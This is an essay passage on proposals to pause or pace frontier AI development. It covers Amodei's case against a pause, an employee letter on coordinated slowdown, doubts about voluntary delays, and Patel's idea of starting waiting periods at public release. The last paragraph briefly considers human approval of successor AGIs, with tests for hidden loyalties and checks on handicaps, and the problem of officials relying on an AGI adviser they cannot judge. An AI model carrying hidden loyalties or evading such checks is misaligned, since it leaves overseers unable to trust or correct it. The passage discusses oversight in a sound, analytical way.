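Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because people would miss out on AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long pause would also delay the gains from trading with AGIs, including people's share of them.

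The other reason is competition. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stopped for two years, people would probably bargain with another company's AGIs instead. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

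Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a voluntary delay sets a company back. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that the waiting period begin only when the public can use the new model, which would also help with unequal access (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). People could then hire the newest model to bargain for them before its maker used it to build a successor. The companies they bargain with could hire it too, and criminals could try to misuse it. Patel answers that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't let it help build the next one.

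If each successor needed human approval, the approving agency could renew the other protections each time by testing the successor for hidden loyalties, setting the size of its deposit and checking that any handicap still worked. But if the officials needed an AGI to help them understand the successor, they would have the shopper's problem of relying on an adviser whose work they can't judge.
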